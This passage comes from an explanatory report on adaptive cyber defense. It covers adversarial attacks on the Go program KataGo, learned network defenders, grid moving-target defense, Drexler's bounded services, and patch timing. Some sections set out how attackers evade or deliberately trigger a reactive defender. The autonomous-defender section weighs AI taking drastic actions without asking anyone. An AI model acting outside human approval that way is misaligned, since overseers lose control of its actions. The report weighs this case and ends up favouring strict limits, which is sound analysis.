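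| Defense | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, until December 2023 | Trick in which the defender gives away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training, until December 2023 | Variant of the ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring and giveaway positions in training, until May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring variant from the last attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
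| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring variant from a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring variant | 78% | 65,536 |

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks in the first two rows to the program's training, but a larger ring still beat the May 2024 version.

Retraining did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defender could beat all the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But that attacker won 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 visits, already a superhuman level, and it had needed less than 5 percent as much computation as the defender to do so.

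Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defenders, so the computation needed to find new attacks limited how many the defender could learn from. The defender also generalized poorly. The ring variants look alike to people, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a simple explanation, but the program treated them as separate problems. Faster retraining of the same kind would cover more variants but might not teach the program the general idea.

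These results are strong evidence against retraining as a complete defense, but they don't cover defenders that learn during play, because each defender was frozen again before the final attacker trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying defenses that update while the attacker is still learning.

### Learned defenses on simulated networks

Researchers have tested defenders that react during an attack on simulated computer networks. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, modeled ten servers. At each step, the attacker can probe one server and takes control of it with probability

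1 − e^(−0.05(n + 1))

where n is the number of earlier probes. The first probe succeeds about 5 percent of the time and the tenth 39 percent. The defender can't see who controls a server but can reinstall it, which removes the attacker and erases their progress. The server then stays offline for seven steps.

The attacker and defender took turns training, each against the other's current mix of strategies, until neither could improve. The resulting defender still chose at random, but from strategies it had learned. The table compares this defender with two fixed rules. A defender who does nothing and faces no attack scores about 98.

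| Attacker's method | Reinstall a random server every four steps | Reinstall based on probes | Learned mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe servers at random | 76 | 89 | 88 |
| Concentrate on the most-probed server | 67 | 93 | 88 |
| Concentrate on the most-probed server, but stop after taking half | 81 | 89 | 88 |

The defender that learned clearly beat one that chose servers at random, but so did the simple rule based on probes. Against an attacker that had also learned, the rule scored 91 and the learning defender scored 92. The rule might do worse against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. The simulation also let the defender see every probe, which a real defender can't count on.

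*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (2020) combines random choice with adaptation. Its defender gives every option equal odds until it has an interaction to learn from, then adjusts the odds after each one.

Learned defenders can also struggle against attackers they haven't met. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), attackers that had learned to use new actions lowered trained defenders' scores significantly more than fixed attack scripts did. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports a significant drop for every defender it tested against an unfamiliar attacker that had learned by trial and error. In its main test without false alarms, a handwritten rule averaged −6,147, a learned defender −6,501, and doing nothing −81,009. Individual scores varied so much that the small difference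 between the first two means little.

A learning defender can also become predictable if it always picks the option it rates highest. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) studies this problem in electricity grids. An attacker who knows the electrical properties of a grid's power lines can falsify the grid's sensor readings without causing an obvious inconsistency. Adjusting these properties makes that knowledge outdated, but most existing methods calculate a single best adjustment for each set of conditions, and an attacker may eventually learn those adjustments.

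Xiao and Weng trained a model to propose five good adjustments at a time. In simulations, a defender that picked at random from the usable ones resisted a learning attacker better than one that always used the highest-scoring one. The random choice kept the attacker from predicting which adjustment the defender would use.

### Avoiding a trigger or setting it off

Any defender that reacts to an attacker gives the attacker some influence over the defender's actions. The attacker can try to stay below the threshold for a response or trigger the response on purpose, as with the crash watchers proposed for Apache.

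The model of Eghtesad and colleagues shows both problems. The rule based on probes reinstalls a server after more than seven probes. But an attacker who stops at seven will already have taken control with probability

1 − e^(−0.05(1 + 2 + … + 7)) = 1 − e^(−1.4) ≈ 75%

The defender then sees no probes on the server, which could mean that the server is safe or that the attacker already controls it. The rule partly deals with this by also reinstalling servers that have gone unprobed for a certain time.

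In one version of the game, the attacker also benefits when servers are offline. An eighth probe is then useful because it forces the defender to reinstall the server. An attacker making one probe per step could keep about one of the ten servers offline most of the time without needing to control any of them.

Random reinstallation avoids both problems because it does not respond to the attacker's actions. It also wastes reinstallations on servers that nobody has attacked, which helps explain its low scores.

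### Drexler's case for bounded services

A system can benefit from adaptation without doing the adapting itself. Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that highly capable AI could consist of many services that each perform a limited task, rather than an agent with broad goals of its own. Some of these services would develop and improve others. A deployed service could then stay fixed while a separate development process, under human direction, learned from the service's failures and produced the next version.

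Drexler accepts that some decisions are too fast for people. Computers already control defensive missiles and high-speed trades, and competition will push more decisions of this kind to AI. Drexler thinks strategy is different because there is usually time to think and mistakes are more serious. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly if necessary.

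Drexler's approach to security relies on preparation. AI systems would compete at designing attacks and defenses, and defenders would use ample resources to deploy the resulting defenses before a dangerous opponent appeared. Defenders would also monitor what potential attackers could physically do and restrict it where necessary. Drexler calls this an abstract sketch and does not settle how the world would reach that state.

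The nine rounds of Go training were a small version of such a competition, and a new attacker still won afterward. This weakens the case for relying on practice attacks alone. But a Go program has to respond to every legal move, whereas a computer's owner can remove a service, limit a program's permissions or cut off a connection. Drexler's proposal depends heavily on limits like these, and he also points out that some practical operating systems have mathematical proofs of security.

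### The case for an autonomous defender

The main argument against relying on bounded services is that they may respond too slowly to new attacks. An administrator would have been too slow to stop the attack on Apache. An automatic rule can react faster, but only to events that its author anticipated. If an attacking AI can invent a new method partway through an attack, the defender may have to invent a response just as quickly. That could mean choosing new goals, moving resources or shutting down services without asking anyone.

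Drexler replies that events requiring a completely new strategy at superhuman speed are likely to be rare, and that people could approve in advance strategies that allow great flexibility in an emergency. This concedes a lot, because a defender with that much flexibility would be hard to distinguish from an autonomous one during the emergency. An attacker could also try to create an emergency to trigger the defender's most drastic responses.

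The argument from speed shows that some responses must be automatic, but not that the defender needs open-ended goals or that greater autonomy would help it handle surprises. In the network simulations, learned defenders also had trouble with new attackers, and a simple rule sometimes did as well as learning. The simulations were small and used much weaker AI than attackers have now, so they can't settle the question. For now, the case is stronger for fast services with strict limits on what they may change and for how long.

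### Patching from outside

Software companies already combine static programs with adaptation by developers. A program stays the same while it runs, and its developers replace it when they learn of a flaw. KataGo's developer did much the same by adding new positions to its training.

AI has made part of this process much faster. For example, OpenAI's automated system wrote patches for all 948 Linux flaws it had confirmed. This fits Drexler's idea of a bounded service well, because the system had a defined task and the computers running Linux didn't need goals of their own.

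A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Sengupta and colleagues observe that cloud companies often hesitate to change a working system because the change might make their service worse. They cite a 2016 forecast that 99 percent of the flaws attackers exploited through 2020 would be ones security professionals had known about for at least a year.

The delay matters because the system stays exposed until the defender responds. Suppose an attacker takes an average of *a* days to find a new working attack after each patch, and the defender then takes *d* days to detect it and install the next patch. The system is exposed for a fraction *d*/(*a* + *d*) of the time.

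| Situation | Days to find an attack | Days to patch | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| AI makes only the attacker ten times faster | 3 | 10 | 77% |
| AI makes both ten times faster | 3 | 1 | 25% |

In the model, there is always another flaw to find. Patching does better if flaws become scarce. This is possible for a well-tested program, but it didn't happen in nine rounds of Go. Randomization can help by increasing the time an attacker needs, unless the attacker's method works under every random draw.

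Patches can also create new weaknesses. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early sometimes forced it to play when passing was the only safe choice. Wang and colleagues took an early version of KataGo and trained it as another adversary against the patched program. It learned to set up these positions, and it consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.
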